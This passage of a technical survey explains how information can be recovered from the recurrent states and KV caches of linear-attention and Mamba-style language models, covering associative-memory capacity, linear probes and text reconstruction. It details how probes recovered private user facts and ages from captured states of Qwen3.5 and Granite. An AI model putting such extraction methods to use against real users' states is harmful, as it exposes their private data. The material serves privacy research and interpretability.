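Under the delta rule with strength 1, the state after the first write is [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The layer reads it with the second key and gets (0.6, 0). The new value differs from this by (−0.6, 1), and the layer adds the outer product of that difference and the second key:

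S = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[−0.36, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]] = [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]

The second key now returns exactly (0, 1), but the first returns (0.64, 0.6). The 0.64 is the 64 per cent of the first value that remains when the keys overlap by 0.6, and the 0.6 is crosstalk from the second value.

| Record | Read with the first key | Read with the second key |
|---|---|---|
| Values as stored | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
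| State, plain addition | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| State, delta rule | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| KV cache, entry looked up directly | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

An investigator can recover either key-value pair intact from the cache by copying its column. But the model's own read of the cache also blends values. With the query (1, 0), the softmax turns the scores 1 and 0.6 into weights of about 0.60 and 0.40, so the attention layer outputs about (0.60, 0.40).

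Someone who knows both keys can also read the first value without crosstalk. The vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the second key and has a dot product of one with the first. Multiplying either the additive state or the delta-rule state by this vector returns the first value, (1, 0). Both states therefore still contain that value, even though multiplying them by its own key doesn't recover it exactly.

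This correction works whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but it is sensitive to errors when keys are nearly parallel. For two keys with an overlap of 0.99, the correcting vector is about seven times as long as a key, and it can magnify rounding errors and the traces of unlisted tokens by the same factor.

*Variational Linear Attention* (2026) uses least squares to build a similar correction into the write. It proves that every key then returns its exact value as long as the keys are linearly independent, so the need for right angles comes from plain addition, not from storing pairs in a matrix. The limit of d pairs still applies. In a test with 24 pairs and 32 dimensions, this method kept perfect recall while DeltaNet's fell to 0.010.

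If one key is the sum of two others, k₁ = k₂ + k₃, any matrix returns for k₁ the sum of what it returns for k₂ and k₃, so no update rule can make the three returned values independent. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) shows that in a three-pair example with the answers Yes and No, Gated DeltaNet gets a third of the queries wrong even with the best possible gates.

### How many pairs a matrix can hold

Exact recall is a strict standard, and a slightly distorted value may be enough to identify what a layer stored. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, predict the distortion under plain addition from the keys alone. For keys of length one and unrelated values of equal length, the cosine similarity between the returned and the stored value is about

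1 / √(1 + the sum of the squared overlaps with the other keys)

In the two-key example this gives 1/√1.36, or 0.86. Random keys with 128 coordinates have an average squared overlap of 1/128, so a head could hold about 14 such pairs at a cosine of 0.95. With 128 pairs the cosine would be about 0.71.

The formula also separates two causes of crosstalk. Random keys overlap by chance, and this overlap shrinks as the keys get more coordinates. Keys also overlap when the stored items resemble one another, and only using different keys would reduce that. The paper's tests used image and medical-scan representations, so they don't show how much crosstalk either cause produces in a language model.

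Many more pairs fit if the reader only has to choose the right value from a known list. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, study n random keys and n random values. To decode a read, they compare it with all n values and take the one with the highest score. The right value scores about 1, while a wrong one gets a random score with a typical size of √n/d. The largest of n such random scores is about √(2 log n) times that size. Setting it equal to 1 gives the threshold

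d² = 2 n log n

They prove that some matrix retrieves every pair above this threshold, and that no matrix does below it. Plain addition is sure to work once d² exceeds 8 n log n. At d = 128, the formulas give roughly 1,160 pairs for the best possible matrix and 350 for plain addition. Both results hold in the limit of large n and d, so these are rough figures for a single head. The results also assume that the candidate values are known in advance, which is rarely true in the deeper layers of a language model, where a token's value depends on the text before it.

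### Retrieval experiments with trained layers

Schlag and colleagues tested whether trained layers reach the limit of d. They gave each model a sequence of key-value pairs, followed by one of the keys as a query. The model could learn its own 64-coordinate key vectors, while the values were fixed vectors at right angles to one another. They trained a new model for each number of pairs, from 20 to 600 in steps of 20.

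Linear attention began to make errors at 60 pairs, close to its limit of 64. Three other versions expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 coordinates before writing, and each began to fail as the number of pairs approached its number of coordinates. Softmax attention did better than all of them, although it had difficulty converging fully above 500 pairs. The layers had evidently learned to place their keys almost at right angles to one another, which was possible because the task involved nothing else.

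A second experiment had 40 writes but only 20 different keys, so many keys were given new values, and the model had to return the latest one. Plain addition failed even though there was room for all 20 keys. The model learned the task with the delta rule, which outperformed every other update rule tested. The delta rule also lowered test perplexity on ordinary text from WikiText-103, from 38.3 to 35.5 for the smaller model and from 33.0 to 31.5 for the larger one. The corresponding transformer results were 34.1 and 29.6.

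Addition fails on repeated keys, so a read may return several values that the text gave at different times. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) found that a one-layer model without a delta rule did no better than guessing among the values a key had received. In a two-layer model, the first layer could read back the old value and the second could write the difference between the new value and the old. The entry stored under a key in an upper layer may therefore be a correction instead of a complete value.

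The delta rule replaces an old value cleanly only if the new key closely matches the old one. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) wrote two random values in turn under noisy copies of one 128-coordinate key, then read the state with the clean key. The result had a higher cosine similarity to the newer value than to the older one, by 0.999 without noise, 0.738 at a noise level of 0.05 and 0.128 at 0.20. With plain addition, the difference stayed within 0.001 of zero. If a text states a fact twice in different words, the state may therefore keep both versions.

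### What a key recovers from a trained model

*LoLA* (2025) measures self-recall error, the distance between a stored value and the value that the state returns for its key. In plain linear attention, the first few key-value pairs had small errors when the layer added them, but later writes soon corrupted them. LoLA stores the pairs with large errors in a small separate cache.

A key can also recover values that the model fails to use. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) trained small models of about 78,000 parameters to recall pairs scattered among distracting tokens, using an mLSTM layer that stores gated sums of outer products. Many training runs never got beyond about 3 per cent accuracy. Yet reading the memory of these failed models with the stored keys, and passing the result through a fitted linear decoder, recovered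 about 52 per cent of the pairs. The same procedure with a wrong key recovered about 5 per cent, so the decoder was not simply outputting likely values. The models had stored much of the information but had not learned to produce queries that retrieve it. This was a synthetic task, and the gap may be smaller in a language model that has learned to use its memory.

### Larger states and separate erase addresses

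*Triadic Linear Attention*, by Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), enlarges the state by giving each token a second, shorter key with E coordinates. The layer writes the product of the value and both keys into a three-dimensional array and reads with two queries. A stored value appears in the result with the weight (k·q)(k′·q′), so crosstalk between two tokens disappears if either their first keys or their second keys are at right angles. If the two tokens in the worked example had the second keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the layer would return both values exactly. An investigator needs both keys to read such a state.

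The number of pairs the state can store without crosstalk rises from d to d × E. In a recall test with small two-layer models, a state with E = 16 held roughly 16 times as many pairs as ordinary linear attention, with only 8 per cent more parameters outside the embeddings. The gain was smaller in language models with 400 million parameters. At E = 4, Gated DeltaNet's average accuracy on six tasks that require recalling details from a text rose from 26.2 to 31.1 per cent. Other ways of quadrupling the state size reached at most 28.5 per cent, and a transformer reached 41.6 per cent.

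*Erase-then-Delta Attention*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), keeps the size of the state but lets a token erase at one address and write at another, where the delta rule uses one key for both. The layer also computes an erase address e and an erase strength γ, and its update is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ)(I − γₜeₜeₜᵀ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The erase address and the write key had an average absolute cosine of about 0.105, close to the 0.07 expected of random directions in 128 dimensions, so the model learned to use separate addresses. With 25 billion parameters, models using this method averaged 49.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 48.3 for Kimi Delta Attention.

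But when Li and colleagues read older values back with their original keys, they recovered more from Kimi Delta Attention than from the model with the higher benchmark scores. Explaining a missing value in such a model also requires the erase addresses of all later tokens, since any of their updates may have erased the value while writing something unrelated.

### One state, many histories

All these readings start from known keys, because different key-value pairs can add up to the same matrix. The additive matrix [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] also results from storing (1, 0.6) under (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) under (0, 1). Both sets of pairs produce the same output for every query, so no test of the matrix can distinguish them.

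If the columns of V are the values and those of K are the keys, then S = VKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A,

S = (VA)(A⁻¹Kᵀ)

and the columns of VA, paired with the rows of A⁻¹Kᵀ, form another possible history. With n pairs and linearly independent keys and values, there are n² numbers to choose freely in A. A matrix can also result from more writes than its rank, which adds further possibilities.

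Softmax attention does not have this ambiguity. *Prediction Is Not a Sufficient Memory State* (2026) proves that a layer with N distinct keys of size d and arbitrary values of size p needs exactly N(d + p) numbers, the size of its KV cache, to respond correctly to every possible next token.

Real models restrict the possible histories of S in several ways:

- **Normalised keys.** Gated DeltaNet scales its keys to length one, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as necessary for stability. This excludes histories that double a key and halve its value, but reduces the free numbers only from n² to n² − n. Both histories in the example pass the test.
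- **A finite vocabulary.** In the first layer, a key and its value depend only on the current token and the few before it that the convolution mixes in. The models of Li and colleagues have a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so with a convolution over four tokens there are about 4 × 10²¹ possible combinations. Most arbitrary pairs of vectors match none of them. In deeper layers, keys and values depend on much more of the text, and no such list is practical.
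- **Many heads and layers.** One text has to account for every matrix at once, including the 288 in Qwen3.5-2B. A history that fits one head by accident is unlikely to fit the others.

Together, these restrictions make it easier to check a guess than to come up with one. An investigator with ten candidate documents can run each through the model and compare the resulting states with the captured state. Without candidates, the restrictions do not provide a practical way to search.

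Some differences between histories leave no trace in the state. For example, a value is lost if the next delta-rule write replaces it at full strength under the same key. Rounding removes other differences: with a constant decay gate of 0.99, a write shrinks below the precision of a 32-bit number after about 1,650 tokens, relative to a new write of the same original size. The size of the state also limits how many texts it can distinguish. A 128-by-128 matrix of 32-bit numbers has 524,288 bits, and a choice among 248,320 tokens takes nearly 18 bits, so beyond about 29,000 tokens there are more possible texts than possible states of one head.

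### The output as weights over past tokens

When the text is known, the recurrence can be rewritten to show how much each token contributes to a read. Substituting the scalar-decay update into itself gives

yₜ = aₜ₁v₁ + aₜ₂v₂ + … + aₜₜvₜ

with aₜⱼ = (αⱼ₊₁ × … × αₜ)(kⱼ·qₜ).

The effective state-size uses the same weights. The weights for all tokens form a table like the attention weights of a transformer, except that they can be negative and need not add up to one. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived these tables for the first Mamba model, which has one per channel. They averaged the tables over channels and multiplied them across layers to trace how the input influences the output, a method already used for transformers. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) gives the derivation for Mamba-2.

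Under the gated delta rule, where later writes also erase, the weight becomes

aₜⱼ = βⱼ rⱼ qₜ,  where rⱼ is the stored key multiplied by each later update matrix in turn, as in the retention calculation.

In the two-key example, the query (0, 1) is at right angles to the first key, but the second write gives the first token a weight of −0.48.

The weights also leave out part of a token's influence, because a token can change what the layer retrieves by setting a gate or altering a later query, even if its value barely contributes to the result. *DeltaTrace* (2026) addresses this for Gated DeltaNet by passing contributions backwards through every memory update to the values, keys, queries and gates, and then to the input tokens.

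All these methods need the keys and gates of every token, and this record grows with the text, as a KV cache does. They can show what a layer did with a known input, but they cannot decode a captured state whose text is unknown. For example, querying the additive matrix above with (1, 0) returns (1, 0.6) under either history. In one history, both tokens contribute, with weights of 1 and 0.6, while in the other, the whole output comes from the first token.

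## Train a classifier to find a chosen fact in the state

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen label, such as which of four cities a user lives in, from the state of a model whose weights stay fixed. Unlike reading a stored value, it doesn't require a key, and unlike testing candidate documents, it doesn't require a list that includes the right one. It does require a large set of other texts for which the investigator already knows the label.

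### The procedure

To find out whether a state retains a user's city, an investigator can write several hundred histories of invented users and assign each user one of four cities at random. The investigator runs each history through the model, copies S at the same point in each, and flattens each 128-by-128 matrix into a list of 16,384 numbers. For Qwen3.5-2B, the heads together give 4,718,592 numbers per history. To reduce the number of inputs, the investigator can train a separate probe for each layer or keep only a sample of the entries, at the same positions in every history.

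The next step is to set aside some of the users for testing and standardise each entry by subtracting its mean over the training users and dividing by its standard deviation. Much of a recurrent state is the same whatever the text, and subtracting the mean removes this shared part and leaves the differences between histories. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) reports that in the median Gated DeltaNet head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a single direction holds 85 per cent of the energy and forms regardless of the prompt, even on random tokens.

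The investigator then fits a linear model. Let zᵢ be the standardised list for history i, and yᵢ a vector with a 1 for the right city and a 0 for each of the others. Ridge regression, a common choice, finds the weights W and offsets b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − W zᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

For a new history, the classifier predicts the city with the highest score. The penalty λ‖W‖² keeps the weights small. Without it, a linear model with 8,192 inputs can nearly always fit 384 histories exactly, even if their labels are random.

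A linear probe computes each score as a weighted sum of the entries of S. If the weights for one head form an outer product u wᵀ, the sum equals uᵀ(S w), so the probe reads the state with the fixed query w and compares the result with u. Other weight matrices add up several such reads. A linear probe can therefore find a fact that the model stores under a similar key in every text, but it can't look up a fact whose key changes from text to text. If one text stores the value (1, 0) under the key (1, 0) and another stores it under (0, 1), reading with (1, 0) returns (1, 0) from the first state and (0, 0) from the second.

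### What each control rules out

Test accuracy means little until the investigator has excluded other ways of getting the answer right.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Chance, or always giving the most common label | The probe only exploits how often each label occurs. |
| Test users who are absent from the training set | The probe recognises individuals and repeats their labels. |
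| Test wording that is absent from the training set | The probe detects a sentence template instead of the fact. |
| Matched histories that lack the fact | The rest of the conversation, or its length, gives the label away. |
| Snapshots from before the fact appears | Something in the set-up correlates with the label. |

A matched history replaces the fact but keeps the rest of the conversation and the number of tokens. The investigator applies the same probe to the state this history produces and scores its predictions against the original user's label. If the predictions are still more accurate than chance, something other than the fact predicts the label.

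### Private facts in Qwen3.5 and Granite

In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to test what someone could learn about a user from a small part of a model's state. They studied two small hybrid models, Qwen3.5-2B and IBM's Granite-4.0-H-350M, and did not give the probes the attention layers' caches.

The Qwen histories described invented users. Each user had a private condition, a "vault word" and three rules for how the model should answer the commands PING, STATUS and VERIFY. Each of these had four possible values. Fu and colleagues trained on 384 users and tested on 128 others, whose histories used different wording. They took the snapshot after a neutral exchange and before any command or question about the facts. All the probes received the same 8,192 entries, or 0.174 per cent of the state. They ran the whole experiment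 twice, with new random seeds.

| What the probe had to predict | Chance | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 25% | 83.6% | 89.1% |
| Vault word | 25% | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Condition and vault word together | 6.25% | 36.7% | 29.7% |
| Rule for PING | 25% | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Rule for STATUS | 25% | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Rule for VERIFY | 25% | 35.2% | 40.6% |
| All three rules together | 1.6% | 7.8% | 10.2% |

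With 128 test users, guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy, with a standard error of about 3.8 points. Accuracy for the condition is far outside that range, while accuracy for the vault word in the second run is only a little over two standard errors above chance.

The small label sets also limit how much we can conclude from these figures. A choice among four options carries 2 bits. If a probe's errors fall evenly on the wrong options, it recovers about 1.1 bits at 83.6 per cent accuracy and about 0.1 at 43.0 per cent. Reading out an arbitrary word that a user typed would require far more information than that.

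However, the probes worked from very coarse data. Fu and colleagues rounded each sampled entry to an 8-bit floating-point number and kept only the count of 1s in its binary code. The count obscures both sign and size, since the code for 1 has three 1s, the code for −1 has four, and the code for 2 has one. Such a small random sample can still work because a write is an outer product, which changes nearly every entry of a head's matrix, so the sample includes some of those changes.

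Fu and colleagues also checked that they had not chosen the sample to suit the labels. With a third set of users, they picked the number of entries using only the condition, the vault word and the PING rule. They then kept this number fixed and trained probes for the other two rules, STATUS and VERIFY. These probes predicted the STATUS rule for 47 of 128 users and the VERIFY rule for 45, both significantly above the 32 expected by chance. The model followed the STATUS rule for 123 users and the VERIFY rule for 124. It could also retrieve the rules from its attention cache, so the gap doesn't show that the probes missed something in the state.

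### Noise and the location of the entries

The Granite experiment was smaller, with 96 training users and 32 test users who had two sessions each. The probe used 8,192 random entries (0.149 per cent of the state) and identified the condition in 68.8 per cent of test sessions in one run and 82.8 per cent in the other. It identified the response rule in every test session in both runs.

Fu and colleagues then added random noise to the counts of the test users.

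| Standard deviation of the noise | Condition | Response rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.8–82.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 49.4–55.2% | 88.6–90.9% |
| 2 | 36.9–41.7% | 68.8–71.1% |

A standard deviation of 2 is a severe distortion for counts that only run from 0 to 8, but the rule was still easy to predict.

When Fu and colleagues selected the 32 entries that best separated the training users' conditions, accuracy was 75.0 per cent in both runs, about the same as with thousands of random entries. In the first run, these 32 entries were spread over 14 layers. The 32 entries that best predicted the response rule were mostly in the last two recurrent layers (24 in one run and 21 in the other).

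The timing of the snapshots may explain some of this. Fu and colleagues took the Granite snapshot after the PING command and just before the response. The late layers may already have been computing the response by then, so the probe could have read that instead of a stored instruction. The Qwen snapshots came before any command, which makes them better evidence of storage and may be one reason their rule accuracies are lower.

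### What remains after 24 turns

To test whether the facts persisted in the state, Fu and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen states taken before any further conversation, then applied it unchanged after 4, 12 and 24 turns about public matters. After 24 turns, when the histories had nearly 950 tokens, the probe still identified the condition for 42.2 per cent of the 128 test users, compared with 21.1 per cent on matched histories with the same public conversation but a different condition. For the response rule, the figures were 45.3 and 25.8 per cent.

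The 42.2 per cent probably understates what the state still contained. Later keys can partly erase a fact, which changes its direction in S, so a probe trained on the earlier direction misses it. A new probe trained on states from turn 24 might do better. Accuracy also did not fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next, which it would have done if the content had simply faded.

The attention cache still held the private text and could have passed the fact back to the state at any later turn, so the fact's persistence in the state does not prove that the recurrent layers kept it throughout. The matched histories can't settle this, since they lack the fact in both the state and the cache. Fu and colleagues did find that moving recurrent states between histories, with the cache left in place, shifts the model's later decisions.

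### Age and other attributes

The remaining probes looked for attributes that the text may not mention. SynthPAI, a public collection of synthetic online profiles, contains 7,823 comments by 300 authors. Fu and colleagues ran the comments through Qwen3.5-2B without the profile labels and sampled 8,192 entries of the state at full value. They then predicted each author's age with a probe trained on other authors.

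The estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the training authors' median age. They were within five years for 47.7 per cent of the authors, compared with 24.0 per cent for the median. Probes for sex, relationship status and education also beat the most common label, after a correction for testing nine attributes, including age. In separate experiments, Fu and colleagues inferred private facts and ages from the power consumption of hardware processing the state.

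All the people in the study are synthetic. Their histories use a few fixed templates and vary less than real conversations, so the same probe could be less accurate on real users.

### When the model never wrote the fact

If a probe doesn't find a fact, the fixed-size state may have run out of room. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tests this explanation with a task in which room should not matter. The model is told whose phone number to find before it reads a phonebook, so it can ignore all the other entries and keep one ten-digit number, or about 33 bits. The recurrent state of each layer in the paper's models has 1,048,576 values.

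The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from NVIDIA and Mistral's Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model for programming. Neither has attention layers, so they can carry information from earlier text only in their recurrent and convolution states. Both became less accurate as the phonebook grew, up to 200 entries for the NVIDIA model and 500 for Codestral Mamba.

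Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" in front of the wanted entry. This added at most two tokens and no information about the number, but it more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The models could evidently store the number when the text next to it marked it as relevant, but struggled when they had to work out its relevance from a name given hundreds of tokens earlier.

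To test whether the difference was already present in the state, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 single-token professions, so that a classifier could handle the task. They captured states from 15,000 prompts, both after the wanted entry and after later entries, then flattened each layer's state and trained a separate linear probe on it. Each probe had about 21 million weights and no penalty on their size, so they guarded against a spurious fit by testing on separate prompts, keeping all states from any one prompt in either the training set or the test set.

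With the flag, the probes identified the wanted profession more accurately and from much earlier layers. In a list of 150 entries, each of the 20 professions occurs seven or eight times on average, so nearly all of them leave some trace in the state. The probe succeeds only if the state distinguishes the wanted profession from the others, for example by holding it more strongly, so a low score does not mean that the state has no trace of that profession.

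### Changing the gates

In Mamba-2, the step size Δ controls both writing and forgetting. Yarden and colleagues compared Δ on the digits of the wanted number with Δ on the digits of other numbers. With the flag, the difference was larger and appeared in earlier layers.

To test whether the step sizes caused the failures, they then ran each phonebook with and without the flag and copied the step sizes Δ from one run to the other, only at the ten digit tokens of the wanted number. With the step sizes from the flagged run, the model was almost as accurate on the unflagged prompt as on the flagged one. Copying them in the opposite direction removed the benefit of the flag. They also multiplied the model's own step sizes at these tokens by a constant. Increasing them brought accuracy close to 100 per cent, and reducing them brought it close to zero.

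This repair is impractical because the experimenter has to know where the answer is. But the state was the same size in every run, so its size did not prevent the model from keeping the number. The model either wrote the number too weakly or wrote later entries too strongly over it. Raising Δ strengthens the write and also clears older material. In a head with A = −1, raising Δ from 0.05 to 0.5 on ten consecutive tokens cuts what remains of the earlier state from 61 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

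Each layer computes the step size Δ from the current token's vector at that layer. To investigate why the models set these step sizes badly, Yarden and colleagues trained probes on the vectors to distinguish the last digit of the wanted number from the last digits of other numbers. With the flag, the probes could detect the difference after one or two layers. Without it, they needed nearly ten layers to reach their full accuracy. Probes trained on the step sizes lagged further behind, improving gradually over roughly ten more layers.

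By then, many of the important writes have already happened. When Yarden and colleagues copied the flagged step sizes into the first layer, then the first two, and so on, most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. In some of these layers, the token's vector already shows that the entry is relevant, but the step sizes do not yet respond. Copying the whole token vector, which also changes the keys and queries, gave a similar pattern, so the step sizes appear to be the main cause.

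The experiments do not show whether the delay comes from Mamba-2's design or its training, and they did not include delta-rule models. Based on these results, an investigator can check why a fact is missing by probing the state immediately after the fact appears and again later. If accuracy is high at first and then falls, decay or later writes have probably removed the fact. If accuracy is low from the start, the model may never have written the fact strongly, and a larger state would not necessarily help.

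### When the probe can't read what is there

A low score can also result from the probe itself. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a small two-block DeltaNet variant to remember 32 new key-value pairs in each sequence. The model picked the right value out of the 32 with a mean accuracy of 99.95 per cent. Setting the first block's state to zero before the question reduced accuracy to 3.4 per cent or less in all three training runs, which is about chance, so the model depended on that state.

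Ridge probes nevertheless failed to reconstruct the values from what the state returned. In a separate training run of the same model, they reached an average cosine similarity of 0.118 for the first block, versus 0.112 for a control probe fitted to shuffled examples. A probe on the model's final hidden vector reached 0.894. The information was therefore available to the model's later layers, but in a form these linear probes could not decode.

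Preparing the data badly can have the same effect. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) probed the final state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model to judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable. The probe gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the states, which pointed in almost the same direction for every sentence, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999.

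But they had first averaged the state over its 16 key coordinates, which is the same as reading S with a query whose coordinates are all 1/16. That query need not match any key the model uses. They also normalised each vector separately, which leaves the part common to all sentences in place. The same averaged states gave 79.0 per cent accuracy on a two-way sentiment task, so they contained information about the sentences. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, a negative result shows only that a linear probe can't decode the property at that point in the model.

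### The same question for a KV cache

With a KV cache, the investigator can choose which tokens' entries to probe. In Qwen3.5-2B, each token adds 6,144 numbers to the cache, so a probe that reads 8,192 numbers, as many as Fu and colleagues sampled from across the state, could cover every cached key and value of the token that names the fact. Finding a word in its own entry is not surprising, so it is more informative to test whether other tokens' entries also reveal it.

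*MEMENTO* (2026) includes such a test on Qwen3 models that write a short summary after each block of reasoning and then drop the block from the cache. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a small neural network to predict the digits from the keys and values of later summary tokens. The network predicted 65.2 per cent of the digits correctly for the 8-billion-parameter model and 71.2 per cent for the 32-billion one when it used the summary written while the block was still visible, although that summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode. Accuracy fell to 26.7 and 23.0 per cent for the next summary, written after the block had been dropped. A summary from before the passcode appeared gave 10 per cent, the same as guessing. No passcode occurred in both the training and the test set, so the network could not succeed by memorising whole codes.

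These figures can't be compared with those for recurrent states, because the models, facts and probes all differ. No published study appears to have trained the same probe on both the recurrent state and the KV cache of one model. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on both the state and the cache in two hybrid models but leaves trained probes to future work. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that trained classifiers recognise some replaced facts that fixed similarity scores between cache entries miss. One of its models is the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B, but the masking experiments change access only to that model's attention cache.

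The nearest comparison is in *S0 Tuning* (2026), which probes both the recurrent state and the residual stream, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The researchers took both from the last prompt token of programming problems, reduced each to 64 dimensions, and trained the same type of probe on each to predict a task-related label. The probe reached an AUC of 0.93 on the best recurrent layer and 0.90 on the best residual-stream layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The difference is small and could be due to chance, because each score is the best of many layers.

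A direct comparison would use the same histories, labels and test users for both records. It would also need to specify which cache entries to include, so that every history gives a list of the same length.

### How probes mislead

A probe can predict a label even when the model hasn't stored the fact, if the topic or wording reveals the label. When this happens, a classifier that reads only the text does about as well. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) probed Qwen3-8B's residual stream for whether a file was locked at a given point in a task. The probes averaged 0.79 accuracy and a simple classifier based on the words in the transcript reached 0.77, so the probes gave little evidence that the model was keeping track of the locks.

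The age estimates of Fu and colleagues also need to be compared with those of a classifier that reads the comments, because subject matter and style can reveal a person's age. Their baseline is the median age, so the result does not show that the model stored an age as such. Someone who obtains the state can still learn the person's age from it, which is a privacy risk.

A probe can score well on new topics by detecting wording that the training and test texts share. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The lies in all three subjects came from similar prompts, so the probe may have detected the prompt template. A probe that relies on the template loses accuracy when the test texts use a different format. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) therefore trains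 probes on role-played deception and tests them on other kinds, such as false reports about insider trading.

A flexible probe can learn the task itself instead of finding an answer that is already in the state. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The investigator trains the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracts its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. The difference is called selectivity. A probe with 85 per cent accuracy on real labels and 80 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, which suggests that it may have learned the task itself. Belinkov reports in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity.

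The random labels have to follow whatever pattern the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes were using a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 AUC in the two models, so they were using more than position. A recurrent state needs this check too, because its rank and magnitude can change as the text gets longer.

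The last problem is having too few users for the number of entries in the state. About 5,500 of the Granite state's 5.5 million entries would pass a one-in-a-thousand test for association with a random label. Choosing the 32 best entries is therefore safe only if the test users are excluded from the choice, and Fu and colleagues chose theirs using only the training users. The usual sign of this problem is perfect accuracy on the training users with near-chance accuracy on new ones, and large differences between runs are another. With 32 test users, chance alone can produce the 14-point difference between the two Granite runs on the condition, even though each user contributed two sessions. An investigator can check for the problem by shuffling the training labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of entries. If accuracy on the test users doesn't then fall to chance,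 information about them has leaked into the training.

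## Reconstruct the original text from the state or from a key-value cache

A probe can only find facts the investigator thought to test for. Reconstructing the text avoids this restriction, but the state or cache must contain enough information to distinguish the original from every other text it might have been.

### The counting limit

A state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible values. If two texts leave a model in the same state, a decoder that sees only the state gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ texts of n tokens. Exact recovery of every such text therefore requires Vⁿ ≤ 2ᵇ, or

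n log₂ V ≤ b

The size of the state limits how much text can be recovered from it, whatever the update rule or decoder. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) state this limit as a theorem about copying in *Repeat After Me*. If a model with a b-bit state reads n random tokens from a vocabulary of size V and then repeats them, it gets the whole text right with a probability of at most 2ᵇ/Vⁿ. If the state is one bit too small, the model can copy at most half of the texts, and if it is one token too small, at most one in V. By their estimate, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has enough bits for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

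Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so an ideal code needs fewer bits for it. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained a transformer of about 340 million parameters whose average loss on most tokens of web text was 2.39 nats, or about 3.4 bits, per token. A token chosen at random from its vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits. With an ideal code based on this model's predictions, a state could hold about four times as many tokens of ordinary text as random tokens.

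### What models learn to copy

Jelassi and colleagues also trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. In a second test, they trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately beyond 50 letters, while a transformer with a position encoding designed for copying stayed almost perfect up to 1,000. A string of 300 random letters carries only about 1,400 bits, so the counting limit doesn't explain Mamba's difficulty.

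The pattern was similar in models pretrained on ordinary text. The prompt contained two copies of a passage and the first word of a third. A Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters copied long passages far more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. When the researchers shuffled the words, the largest Mamba model failed on every passage of 300 tokens, which suggests it had relied on the predictability of normal text. Jelassi and colleagues pointed out that the large Mamba models had enough bits to store these passages and concluded that the transformer architecture makes copying easier to learn.

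Later experiments show how much training can change this. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single linear-attention layers specifically to copy random tokens, and froze the state while the layer produced the copy. Across six different update rules, small models copied about one token correctly for every 30 numbers in the state. They then tested layers the size of those in their language models on 4,096 random tokens from the full vocabulary.

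| Update rule | Accuracy | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 91.4% | 3,743 |
| Delta rule (DeltaNet) | 90.4% | 3,701 |
| Gated delta rule (Gated DeltaNet) | 88.0% | 3,605 |
| One decay gate per head | 83.7% | 3,428 |
| Per-channel decay | 66.8% | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 48.5% | 1,988 |

All six states were the same size. The two rules with a separate gate for each key coordinate did worst because many of those gates never learned to stay close to 1, so the layer kept erasing what it had stored. These accuracies come from teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct previous tokens at every step. A layer that is 90 per cent accurate under teacher forcing could not write out the whole passage without those correct tokens.

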